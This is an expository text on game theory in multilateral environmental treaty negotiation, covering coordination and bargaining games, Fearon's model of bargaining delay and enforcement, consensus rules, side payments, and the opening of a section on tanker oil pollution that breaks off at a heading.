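# Coordination games and bargaining games in multilateral environmental negotiation: when deep coordination is reachable

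## Coordination games, bargaining games and the meaning of depth

In multilateral environmental negotiation, three or more governments write common rules for a problem that crosses their borders, such as oil pollution at sea, the thinning of the ozone layer or climate change. No higher authority can make governments sign a treaty or comply with one, so a treaty lasts only if its parties find it worth keeping. To work out when they will, economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

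In a coordination game, several outcomes would be stable once reached, and the players' main task is to settle on the same one. In a bargaining game, several agreements would leave everyone better off than no agreement, but the players rank them differently, and each may hold out for its favourite so long that they reach no agreement. The difference matters to a government deciding what to propose. If the talks are mostly about coordination, a clear proposal and some confidence in the other parties may be enough to reach agreement, and even a demanding treaty could hold without penalties. If they are mostly about bargaining, at least one party has to accept less than it wants. A further difficulty with many environmental treaties is that each party would like the others to comply while it quietly does not.

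### Four small games

A game consists of the players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. In each table, state A chooses a row and state B chooses a column. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Wood (2010), in *Climate Change and Game Theory*, writes the condition as π<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>\*, s<sub>−i</sub>\*) ≥ π<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>−i</sub>\*) for every player i. Here π<sub>i</sub> is the payoff of player i, s<sub>i</sub>\* is its equilibrium choice, s<sub>i</sub> is any other choice it could make, and s<sub>−i</sub>\* is the other players' equilibrium choices. The definition requires only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

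Pure coordination is the simplest case. Suppose two coastal states must each choose which of two kinds of equipment to require on ships, and a ship can carry only one kind.

| | B: standard 1 | B: standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A: standard 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A: standard 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching cells are equilibria and neither state cares which one results, so any convention works. In *Why Nations Cooperate*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1990) gives as examples Western Europe's common railway gauge and the rule that flight control centres keep enough English speakers on duty for pilots who do not speak the local language.

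The stag hunt, or assurance game, is named after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. Two states might face a similar choice when deciding whether to invest in a costly clean technology that is worth the investment only if both adopt it.

| | B: invest | B: hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **A: invest** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: hold back** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

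Again there are two equilibria, but now both states prefer the same one. They may still fail to reach it if each doubts that the other will invest, because a state that invests alone gets nothing, while a state that holds back is sure of 3.

In the battle of the sexes game, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The name comes from the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

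| | B: A's draft | B: B's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **A: A's draft** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A: B's draft** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either draft treaty is an equilibrium once both states have accepted it. State B prefers A's draft to no treaty, but it would still rather have A accept B's draft.

The prisoners' dilemma is a different matter. These are the payoffs that Wood uses for two countries deciding whether to cut pollution.

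| | B: abate | B: pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **A: abate** | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| **A: pollute** | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by polluting, 11 instead of 10 if B abates and 1 instead of 0 if B pollutes. The same goes for B. The only equilibrium is for both to pollute and get 1 each, though both would get 10 by abating. Joint abatement is the obvious agreement to sign, but each state gains by breaking it. The prisoners' dilemma is therefore a problem of keeping an agreement, while pure coordination, the stag hunt and battle of the sexes are problems of reaching one. A conference that only lets the parties talk can solve the problem of reaching an agreement, but it does not change the payoffs of a prisoners' dilemma.

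### Dividing ten

Battle of the sexes allows two agreements, but real negotiators can usually write a treaty in many ways. The Nash demand game, which John Nash published in 1953, models this wider choice. Two states have 10 units of benefit to share, and each names a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each state gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

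Suppose A demands 6 and B demands 4. If A raises its demand to 7, the total is 11 and A's payoff drops from 6 to 0. If A lowers its demand to 5, it gets 5. The same reasoning applies to B, so the pair is an equilibrium. So is every other pair of positive demands that sums to exactly 10, even one as unequal as 9 and 1, because the state that gets 1 would get 0 if it asked for more. There are nine such pairs in whole numbers and infinitely many if fractions are allowed.

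Demands of 5 and 4 are not an equilibrium, because either state could claim the unit left over. Neither are demands of 6 and 6, because A could lower its demand to 4 and get 4 instead of nothing. But if both states demand the whole 10, neither can gain by changing its demand alone, so this pair is also an equilibrium. Any demand by A above zero, such as 3, still takes the total over 10 and leaves A with nothing, and a demand of zero gets it nothing either. Deadlock can therefore be stable even where nine different settlements would make both sides better off.

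With five states there are many more possible settlements. Five positive whole numbers can sum to 10 in 126 ways, from an equal 2 each to a lopsided 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and every one of these is an equilibrium. Deadlock also becomes much easier to fall into. Two states deadlock only if both demand everything, but five can deadlock if each demands 2.5, half a unit above an equal share. Any four of those demands already use up the 10, so a state gains nothing by lowering its own demand, even to zero. In general, n states are stuck once each demands 10/(n − 1), where an equal share would be 10/n. With 190 states, about as many as take part in the United Nations climate talks, that demand is only about half a percent above an equal share.

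Two of the five states could break the deadlock by acting together. If both cut their demands from 2.5 to 1.25, the total falls to 10 and each of the two gains 1.25. The other three gain twice as much, which is another source of grievance. Neither state can break the deadlock alone, so the two face a coordination problem within the bargaining problem. In the model, a single demand that is too high makes the whole deal fail, whereas governments can often sign a treaty without the most demanding party. The model fits best where conference rules require consensus, or where the treaty would be worthless to the rest without one large state.

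Players in a repeated game can learn from earlier rounds. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) studies players who base each demand on the result of the previous round. In the model, a player that asked for less than half keeps its demand about the same if the two demands exceeded the total, because it infers that the other side must have asked for far more. If the demands were compatible and left a surplus, the same player raises its demand proportionally to claim what was left.

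### A border of degree

By the usual definition a coordination game is one with two or more equilibria in which the players need to settle on the same one. The Nash demand game has many equilibria, and its players do need to settle on the same one. It is a coordination game, then, with a conflict of interest built into it. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017), a mathematical study of how populations of players drift from one convention to another, treats the demand game as one of its applications. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, comes at the same point from the side of bargaining. A bargaining problem in his definition is a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently, and he describes battle of the sexes and chicken as minimal models of it. (In chicken two drivers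 speed towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and both dread the crash.)

The difference between coordination and bargaining games is one of degree, and it can be measured. Suppose two states must choose between two draft treaties, each dividing 10 units, and each state prefers the draft that gives it the larger share. If they choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, the game has two equilibria in which they pick the same draft and a third in which each picks at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the drafts. In this third equilibrium, the states match 50 percent of the time when both drafts divide the benefit 5 and 5, 48 percent when the split is 6 and 4, and only 18 percent when it is 9 and 1, because each state then usually picks the draft that favours it. So although the 6 and 4 game has the same structure as the 9 and 1 game, the first behaves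 much like pure coordination, while the second is mainly a conflict over which draft to adopt.

Stein likewise observes that the more the players' interests conflict, the harder it is for them to coordinate. He adds that a coordination rule can settle the conflict in two different ways. At a crossroads, the rule might be that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, so the same driver always wins. Or the car on the right might go first, so each driver wins some of the time. Stein calls the Cadillac rule coordination for the powerful. Both rules prevent collisions, and a driver who breaks either one risks a crash.

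The prisoners' dilemma does not fall on this scale, because dividing the gains more equally shortens a dispute over which draft to adopt but does not remove the incentive to cheat on the adopted draft.

### How players settle on one equilibrium

A game with 126 equilibria predicts very little by itself. Something outside the bare payoffs, or some further principle, has to single one out.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described focal points, outcomes that players expect one another to choose because they stand out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it, and many answered Grand Central Station at noon. In the demand game, an equal split stands out in the same way, with 5 each for two players or 2 each for five states. Round numbers and equal percentage cuts have a similar pull in treaty talks. Focal points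 work less well when the players differ. An equal share per country, an equal share per person and an equal percentage cut are all simple and look fair, but they give very different results for a small rich state and a large poor one. Each government can then sincerely believe that the principle that suits it is the obvious choice.

In the stag hunt, payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does better in it than in any other equilibrium, and here that is the one in which both invest. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is safer for a player unsure of what the others will do. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to invest or hold back. Investing then gives A an average of 2 (half of 4 plus half of 0), while holding back gives 3. The equilibrium in which both hold back is therefore risk-dominant, and A should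 invest only if it thinks B is more than 75 percent likely to invest.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a formal procedure that picks a single equilibrium by applying tests such as payoff dominance and risk dominance in turn. *General Social Agents* (2025) ran it on 1,500 symmetric two-player games, one of which had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. Among the games with several symmetric equilibria, the procedure selected a payoff-dominant one in 328 and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. These counts depend on how the games were sampled and on the order of the tests, and they don't measure what people do. Still, they make it hard to assume that players will reach the outcome that is best for all.

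Stein did assume something close to that for the stag hunt. He expected two states that know each other's preferences to reach the better outcome by themselves; extradition treaties, in his example, only supply assurance. This is plausible for two states that know each other well, but less so as the number of states grows. An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has n players who each choose an effort between 0 and 1 and receive four times the lowest effort anyone makes, minus twice their own. Any level of effort that all share is an equilibrium, and full effort is the best of them, worth 2 to each player. But a player who makes full effort gets −2 if anyone else makes none. Suppose that every other player makes full effort with the same independent probability and otherwise makes none. With two players, full effort is worth the risk once that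 probability exceeds 50 percent. With five players it must exceed 84 percent, and with twenty, 96 percent. Few environmental problems depend so completely on the weakest contributor, and a treaty that benefits its members once most states have joined is less fragile, but where each state needs all the others, a large group needs far more confidence in each member than a pair does.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance helps much in dividing 10 units, because one side can gain only what the other loses. Nash had proposed an answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), three years before he published the demand game. He asked what two rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences should expect to get. He started from what each has if they do not cooperate, now known as the disagreement point, and set conditions for a reasonable answer. No other available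 deal should be better for both. If the situation is symmetrical, the two should gain equally. If some of the deals they would have rejected anyway become unavailable, the answer should stay the same. It should also not depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains over the disagreement point.

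With 10 units to share and nothing for either side if talks fail, an equal split makes the product of the two sides' gains 25, against 24 for a split of 6 and 4 and 21 for 7 and 3. Suppose instead that A would have 4 units even without a treaty, perhaps because the pollution mostly drifts away from its territory. An equal split would then give A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 5, for a product of 5. A split of 7 and 3 gives each a gain of 3, for a product of 9, the highest possible. A gets the larger share because it would do better than B without a treaty. A government that wants a larger share therefore has a reason to act as if failure would not harm it, even if it would.

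Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described a second way to reach a solution, by modelling the negotiation itself as a game in which each side acts alone. His 1953 article, which Duman and Trockel identify as the origin of what economists now call the Nash program, used the demand game for this purpose. To get from many equilibria to one, Nash smoothed the game. Suppose that nobody knows exactly where the limit of 10 lies, so that a slightly higher demand brings a slightly higher risk of a clash. A state asking for 7 has more to lose from that extra risk than a state asking for 3. The first state does better to lower its demand a little, while the second can raise its own, and they stop when both ask for about 5. This result depends on how one models the players' uncertainty and errors. *Positive feedback in coordination games* finds a different division when players depart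 from the current convention intentionally.

Governments do not fully know each other's preferences. Fearon notes that each is usually unsure of the least the other would accept, which leaves room to bluff. The Nash solution is most useful as a benchmark. Analysts can use it to work out in which direction an advantage at the disagreement point should shift a treaty's terms, but it is less useful for predicting how long the parties will take to sign.

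### How the games entered the study of treaties

Political scientists began using these models seriously in the 1980s to explain why states that answer to nobody build international regimes, lasting arrangements that constrain their choices. Stein (1982) argued in *Coordination and collaboration* that regimes meet two different needs. In a dilemma of common interests, of which the prisoners' dilemma is the classic case, independent choices lead to an outcome that everyone would like to leave. States then need collaboration, Stein's term for rules that define cheating and the means to detect it. His examples include arms control and the International Coffee Agreement, which had elaborate enforcement provisions. In a dilemma of common aversions, states want to avoid the same outcome, such as a midair collision, but can do so in more than one way. They then need only coordination, which conventions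 can supply.

Coordination is self-enforcing in Stein's account because a state that departs from the common standard immediately hurts itself. It therefore has no reason to cheat in secret. If it does depart, it does so openly, accepting some loss to push the others towards a different standard. Economists commonly use "self-enforcing" more broadly. The economist Lester Telser had applied it to any agreement that a party keeps because breaking it would bring losses later, including retaliation by the other parties. For Stein, the loss must be immediate and come from the departure itself. An agreement that survives only through the threat of retaliation is therefore self-enforcing in Telser's sense but not in Stein's, and much disagreement about environmental treaties depends on which sense an author means.

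Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the habit of treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and offered coordination as a complement to it rather than a replacement. He extended both games beyond two players and two choices, and compared them by the number of strategies, rounds and players and by the distribution of power. He expected the two games to produce regimes that differed in their stability, their need for formal organisation, their adaptability and the role of a dominant state.

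Stephen Krasner gave the conflict inside coordination much more weight. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) he studied broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing by satellite. He argued that states in these fields disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and were seldom stuck at an outcome that all of them wanted to leave. Relative power, in his view, largely explained the choice. Stein's account of the radio spectrum supports this view. For decades countries claimed free frequencies and registered them with an international board. As new states came into being and the band filled up, latecomers risked having no frequency at all. They demanded planned allocation in place of first come, first served, a convention that had looked neutral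 but favoured those who arrived early.

All three authors sorted issues by the game that best described them. Fearon later objected that states nearly always face both problems in turn, first bargaining over terms and then enforcing what they agreed.

### Depth

The depth of a treaty is how far it moves its parties from what each would have done without it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the standard definition in 1996. This baseline is easy to confuse with what the parties did before the treaty.

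A version of Wood's emissions game shows the difference. Each of two states gains 30e − e²/2 from its own emissions, e, and suffers damage equal to half the square of the two states' total emissions. A state that ignored the damage would emit 30. But each state is harmed by its own emissions too, so even without a treaty each emits only 10, the Nash equilibrium. Their combined payoff is highest when each emits 6. A treaty that capped each state's emissions at 10 would have no depth, even though 10 is two thirds below 30, because both states would emit 10 without it.

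The same numbers show why deeper agreements are harder to enforce in a prisoners' dilemma. The last column shows how much a state gains by emitting the amount that maximizes its own payoff while the other state keeps to the agreed level.

| Agreed emissions per state | Depth (cut from 10) | Gain to each state if both comply | Extra gain to a state that cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 17.5 | 2.25 |
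| 8 | 2 | 30 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 40 | 36 |

Increasing a treaty's depth from 1 to 4 slightly more than doubles its benefit but multiplies the temptation to cheat by sixteen. Goodwill or mild embarrassment can sustain a shallow treaty, but not a deep one in this game.

Not every game has this property. In the stag hunt, a state may invest when it would never have done so alone, yet if it expects the other state to invest, it would lose by holding back. An agreement can therefore be deep and still give no state a reason to leave. Scott Barrett (2016), an economist at Columbia University, has urged climate negotiators to consider this possibility. He argued that they had repeatedly treated climate as a prisoners' dilemma and relied on voluntary contributions, although the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. His advice works only if the payoffs are those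 of a coordination game, so something in the physical problem or the design of the treaty has to make a state worse off if it leaves.

Authors disagree about what counts as coordination. Most game theorists class Chicken as coordination with conflicting interests, but the philosopher David Lewis, whose definition is stricter, would not have counted it as a coordination problem. Stein thought that either coordination or collaboration could solve it, and Krasner, as Fearon points out, grouped it with the prisoners' dilemma. In writing on climate policy, some political scientists reserve "coordination" for agreements that enforce themselves, yet say that the "deep coordination" needed to supply a public good (a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it) has a structure resembling a prisoners' dilemma, which means that it does not enforce itself. It is more useful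 to define deep coordination as joint action in which the parties change policy far beyond what each would do alone, whether or not this requires outside enforcement.

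## Treaties as a bargain followed by enforcement

Suppose two governments agree that acid rain is worth reducing. Before either can comply with a treaty or cheat on it, they have to settle how much each will cut, by what date, and who will pay for the equipment. Fearon thought that nearly every issue involves bargaining over terms and then enforcing them, so he objected to sorting issues into coordination games and prisoners' dilemmas.

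Fearon thought the sorting had also misdirected research. Scholars who reduced an issue to two choices per state argued over what "cooperate" meant when the negotiators were still deciding that. Many treated the repeated prisoners' dilemma as a model of negotiation, although its payoff table has only one cooperative outcome and so leaves nothing to bargain over. Fearon accepted that a few agreements largely enforce themselves, but in most cases the parties can see reasons to renege, so they set up some way to monitor one another.

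### Holding out for the better deal

Fearon's model has two states. A deal is a number z between 0 and 1. While both states comply, state 1 gets z a year and state 2 gets 1 − z. Only two deals, x and y, are feasible, with x > y, so state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y. Until they agree, state 1 loses c<sub>1</sub> a year and state 2 loses c<sub>2</sub>.

The negotiation is a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give in accepts the other's preferred deal. Each state chooses how long to hold out. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a benefit counts if it comes later. At r = 0.05, a benefit a year away counts about 5 percent less than the same benefit today. Political scientists say states with a low r have a long "shadow of the future".

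Take x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and a loss of 0.2 a year for each state without a deal. If state 1 waits a year, it forgoes the 0.4 it could have had under y and loses 0.2 as well, so waiting costs it 0.6. If state 2 gives in, state 1 gains an extra 0.2 a year for good, which at r = 0.05 is worth 0.2/0.05 = 4 today. A 15 percent yearly chance of winning 4 is worth 0.6, exactly the cost of waiting. If state 2 were more likely than that to give in, state 1 would keep waiting, and if it were less likely, state 1 would concede at once. In equilibrium, therefore, each state gives in at random at a rate of 15 percent a year. The two rates add up to 30 percent, and the talks last 1/0.30, or about 3.3 years, on average. The general formula is

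expected delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> − (x − y)])

The top line is the yearly difference between the two deals. The square bracket is the two states' combined loss from a year of waiting, compared with each accepting the deal it likes less.

At r = 0.01 the prize is worth 20 instead of 4. A 3 percent yearly chance of winning it is enough to keep a state waiting, and the average delay rises to 16.7 years. Widening the gap between the deals also lengthens the delay. With x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, the delay at r = 0.05 is 15 years, because the prize has tripled and the worse deal is so poor that a state gives up little by refusing it.

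These figures are for the slowest equilibrium. The same game has others in which one state concedes immediately, either for certain or with some probability, and the model does not determine which one the states will play. Fearon therefore predicts long stalemates only in some cases. When the stakes are small compared with the loss from having no deal, states can agree quickly even in the slowest equilibrium. In his example, with x = 1, y = 0, a discount rate of 10 percent and a loss of 5 a year for each state, the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time.

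### Keeping the deal

Once the states have agreed on a deal, they play a repeated prisoners' dilemma. A state that cheats while the other complies gets a a year, where a is greater than 1 and so more than any deal could give it. The other state takes Δ years to notice and respond. Fearon assumes a severe punishment, the "grim trigger", under which both states stop complying for ever once either catches the other cheating. State 1 therefore compares z a year for good with a a year for Δ years, followed by a permanent loss of c<sub>1</sub> a year. State 2 makes the same comparison with 1 − z and c<sub>2</sub>. Both will keep the deal if

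rΔ ≤ min{ln[(a + c<sub>1</sub>)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c<sub>2</sub>)/(a − 1 + z)]}

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The expressions with c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the limits for states 1 and 2, respectively. The smaller limit applies to the deal as a whole, because a deal lasts only as long as the more tempted state keeps it. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the poor share has more to gain by cheating.

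In the table, a is 2 and the yearly loss stays at 0.2 for each state. "Longest lag" is the longest detection lag at which both deals would still hold. All periods are in years.

| Discount rate | Deals 0.6 and 0.4: longest lag | Deals 0.6 and 0.4: expected delay | Deals 0.8 and 0.2: longest lag | Deals 0.8 and 0.2: expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 15 |
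| 0.01 | 31.8 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 75 |

States that value the future more can keep a deal even if cheating goes undetected for decades, but they also take much longer to reach one. Earlier writers on cooperation had stressed only that valuing the future helps states keep deals, although Snidal suggested in 1985 that repeated interaction might make states more particular about terms. He expected the stability of coordination to matter more.

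Patient states lose less than the years of delay suggest, because although they wait longer, each year of waiting matters less to them. In the slowest equilibrium, each state is indifferent between holding out and conceding at once, so on average it gets no more than it would have by accepting the worse deal immediately. If the better deal is worth 0.6 to a state and the worse one 0.4, the two states together get 80 percent of the value of an immediate agreement, whatever the discount rate. The loss could be larger if pollution builds up during the talks. In the model every year of deadlock does the same harm, whereas the condition of a lake or the atmosphere may get steadily worse.

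The grim trigger also works better between two states than among many. If one small party to a treaty with 190 members cheats, the others are unlikely to abandon the treaty, particularly if they would suffer from the extra pollution.

### Which talks begin, and who gets the better terms

If neither deal could hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to improve monitoring, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. Governments put real effort into talks mainly when they expect they can enforce the result. Fearon calls this a selection effect, and it makes the record of past negotiations misleading. Researchers find governments arguing over terms, seldom worrying about cheating, and mostly complying afterwards, but they would find the same if fear of cheating had already ruled out the most valuable agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had similarly argued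 that states can choose how deep a treaty goes and will go only as far as they think they can enforce.

Nuclear testing is one of Fearon's examples. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all tests, and the main obstacle was inspections on Soviet soil. That year they agreed instead on a limited ban, which needed no inspectors because each could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere. A researcher who started from the signed treaty would conclude that monitoring had not been much of a problem. Fearon recommends following a whole issue over time and asking whether leaders believed they were giving up large gains for lack of enforcement. Leaders who believed this should have been trying hard to improve enforcement.

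The enforcement condition also affects the terms. Suppose each possible deal gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2, the discount rate is 0.05 and cheating takes three years to detect, so that rΔ is 0.15. If state 2 loses 0.2 a year without a treaty, it would keep even the deal that gives it only 0.2, because rΔ is below its limit of 0.20. If it loses only 0.05 a year, its limit falls to 0.13 and it would break that deal. State 1 can foresee this, so the two states can sign only the deal that gives state 2 the larger share. A state that loses less without a treaty therefore gets better terms, because it can credibly promise to keep fewer of the deals that are bad for it.

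The war of attrition itself works the other way when the states know each other's costs. State 1 has to concede at a rate that leaves state 2 indifferent between waiting and conceding, so state 1's rate depends on state 2's costs. In the example with deals of 0.6 and 0.4, raising state 2's yearly loss to 0.4 raises state 1's concession rate to 20 percent a year, while state 2's stays at 15 percent. The state that loses less by waiting therefore concedes more often, which is hard to believe of real governments. The result disappears when costs are private.

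### Private costs and compromise offers

In Fearon's version with private information, each state knows its own yearly loss from deadlock but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. A deal is worth 1 a year to the state that gets its preferred terms and 0 to the state that concedes. A state that loses c a year will hold out for up to (1/r) ln[c/(2(c − 1))] years, where r is the discount rate. At r = 0.05, that is about 2.4 years for a state that loses 1.8 a year and 22 years for one that loses 1.2. In this version, the state that loses less from deadlock always gets its preferred deal. Any government can claim that it does not need a treaty, but a long wait is evidence that the claim is true, because a government that really doesn't need one loses less by waiting.

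Delay still increases as r falls. The talks end when the less stubborn of the two states quits, which on Fearon's assumptions happens after about 0.31/r on average, or roughly six years at r = 0.05. Fearon puts the average delay at about 1/r, but that is when the more stubborn state would have quit.

A more obvious objection is that two states stuck between 0.6 and 0.4 could settle on 0.5. Fearon replies that a government may find it very hard to build support at home for a new offer, so international talks often look like a wait for someone to back down. But he concedes the theoretical point. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two fully informed players take turns making any offer they like, and they agree immediately however patient they are, so patience affects only their shares. Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning players different payment delays,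 a week or a month for each round of disagreement, and found that patience was a significant source of bargaining power.

When players can make any offer but do not know each other's limits, theorists have found some equilibria in which delay vanishes as players lose less by waiting, and others in which delay grows because a strong player has to wait longer to prove that it is strong. Fearon's result is therefore possible in real negotiations, but it does not hold in all of them.

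Some evidence supports Fearon's model, which implies that states should settle quickly when the benefits of cooperation will be short-lived. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Agreements without an end date had taken twice as long to negotiate as those with one and other short-term agreements. Patience may not explain the whole difference, because governments may also reserve open-ended treaties for more important issues, which take longer to negotiate for other reasons. In a laboratory experiment, Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) found that a higher chance of meeting again made bargaining less efficient, but it explains this differently from Fearon. In Tingley's game, the players' bargaining strength changes over time, and a player cannot trust a rival who is about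 to become stronger to respect the current division.

### Many parties and the consensus rule

In multilateral negotiations, a state that holds out risks the others signing without it. Fearon notes that this risk acts much like a higher discount rate. If the discount rate r is 0.01 and a state sees a 4 percent chance each year that the others will go ahead alone, it should bargain roughly as if r were 0.05. In the example with deals of 0.6 and 0.4, that would cut the average delay from 16.7 years to 3.3. During negotiations on the Single European Act, France and Germany used this threat against Britain by raising the prospect of a free trade area between themselves whenever the talks stalled. The threat does not work against a state whose participation the treaty needs, and a consensus rule makes every state's participation necessary.

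Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, analyzed how requiring consensus affects negotiation over a fixed total. At the start of each round, every state announces the smallest share it will accept. The announcement binds the state for that round with probability ρ. Otherwise the state has an excuse to back down, for instance because new emissions data have undercut its public justification. One state, picked at random, then proposes a division, and its own announcement lapses. If the proposal fails, the states try again in the next round.

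Suppose three states need unanimity, announcements bind half the time, and each round of delay reduces the total's value by 10 percent. In one equilibrium every state demands about 42 percent. These demands are incompatible, so a deal requires at least one of the two states responding to the proposal to be able to back down, which happens in 75 percent of rounds. No state gains by demanding less, because a demand low enough to make agreement more likely would give it only what it could expect from waiting. Delay grows with the number of states, because all but one of the responding states must be able to back down in the same round. The chance of this is 31 percent with five states and 2 percent with ten, so ten states need 51 rounds on average.

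An equilibrium with these aggressive demands always exists under unanimity. A second equilibrium, with moderate demands and immediate agreement, exists only if announcements bind often enough. For three states, ρ must be at least one half, and this minimum rises with the number of states.

If a deal needs the consent of all but one state, the delay disappears. A proposer can leave out whichever state demands the most, so the states undercut each other until none demands more than it could expect to get by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, reached the same conclusion for the case where announcements also bind the proposer. But the states in their model divide a fixed total, which does not shrink when one of them gets nothing. An environmental treaty can lose much of its value if the state left out is a large polluter, and a government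 that has lost a vote may refuse to ratify. Unanimity also protects every state from a deal that would harm it.

Field data fit the prediction about the number of countries. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. But a treaty with more members need not be shallower. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the usual argument for a trade-off between breadth and depth assumes that all members must adopt the same level of policy. In his bargaining model, members may adopt different levels, and the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems.

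### Paying for agreement

Money gives negotiators another way to settle a dispute over terms. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely and without cost over harm that one does to another, they will reach an outcome that captures every joint gain. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay point out in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* that between states this requires side payments, which are money or other benefits that make a party willing to accept an agreement.

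Suppose an upstream state can cut river pollution by x units, which costs it x² and is worth 12x − x² to the state downstream. The upstream state makes one final offer. If the offer fails, the upstream state loses 20, perhaps through trade retaliation, and the downstream state gets its outside option, or disagreement point. If neither state can pay the other, the upstream state offers the smallest cut its neighbour will accept, which is 1 unit if the outside option is worth 11 and 2 units if it is worth 20. If they can make payments, the cut is 3 units in both cases, because that gives the largest joint gain. Bargaining strength then affects only what the downstream state pays, which is 16 if its outside option is worth 11 and 7 if it is worth 20.

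Side payments can therefore remove the conflict over policy, but the states still disagree about who should pay whom, and how much. In the model, a single final offer settles this, but real governments could hold out over the payment just as they do over a treaty's terms. Compromise is still easier over money than between two incompatible treaty designs, because money is easy to divide. Kennard and colleagues cite a dispute over American cotton subsidies. After the World Trade Organization ruled against the subsidies in 2008, the United States kept them and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

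Payments work less reliably when outside options are private. Suppose the upstream state knows only that its neighbour's outside option is worth between 0 and 25, with every value equally likely. A deal could leave both better off in every case, but the upstream state does best to offer the 3-unit cut for a payment of 8, which its neighbour will refuse if its outside option is worth more than 19. The talks then fail 24 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent without payments. Without payments, the upstream state can offer more only by cutting more pollution, and at that point an extra unit of clean water is worth more to its neighbour than it costs to provide. A concession in money costs exactly what it is worth, so the upstream state concedes less when payments are possible. Kennard and colleagues show that side payments improve the deals states reach but can make states less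 likely to reach one.

Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, identified another obstacle, which matters most for deep treaties. He calls cooperation deep if it requires large policy changes that are hard to reverse. After making such changes, a state may depend so heavily on continued cooperation that a less dependent partner can demand new terms. For example, a small country that had closed its power stations and bought electricity from a neighbour would be exposed to such demands.

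Suppose shallow cooperation is worth 1 unit in total, split equally between two states, and deep cooperation is worth 4. If deep cooperation later broke down, the more vulnerable state would be left with −7 and the stronger one with −1. When they renegotiate, each gets what it would have after a breakdown plus half the gain from avoiding one, in line with Nash's solution. The stronger state ends up with 5 and the vulnerable one with −1, so the vulnerable state would refuse deep cooperation at the outset. If everyone knew which state was vulnerable, the stronger state could solve this problem by paying the other 2 in advance. The stronger state would then end up with 3 and the vulnerable one with 1, both more than the half unit each gets from shallow cooperation.

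When vulnerability is private information, however, the stronger state has a reason to claim that it is vulnerable too. If its partner is vulnerable, the claim saves it from paying compensation. If its partner is strong and honest, the claim earns it a payment. Because it gains from lying either way, governments cannot believe such claims. Pairs of unequal states therefore settle for shallow cooperation, even though arranging payments costs nothing and the deep agreement is worth four times as much. In some cases the vulnerable state even has to pay the stronger one to admit its strength. Urpelainen sees a parallel in the 1988 free trade agreement between the United States and Canada, in which Canada made most of the concessions, though a large country's ordinary bargaining advantage could also explain that.

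A vulnerable state could try to prove its position by doing something a stronger state would find too burdensome to imitate. Urpelainen doubts that many such signals exist, since stronger states can usually bear policy changes more easily. States could also hand the work to an international organisation, so that no partner could later demand concessions by threatening to stop cooperating. This may suit multilateral aid, where governments only have to contribute money, but it does little for pollution, which each government still has to cut at home.

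## Oil pollution from tankers: from discharge limits to an equipment standard

Most pollution starts inside one country, where only that country's government can regulate it. Tankers are an exception because a ship registered in one state has to load and unload in the ports of others, which can regulate it too. For decades governments made little use of this power and tried, largely without success, to limit how much oil captains could pump into the sea. In the 1970s they began to regulate how tankers were built and equipped, and nearly every owner complied.

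### Limits on discharges
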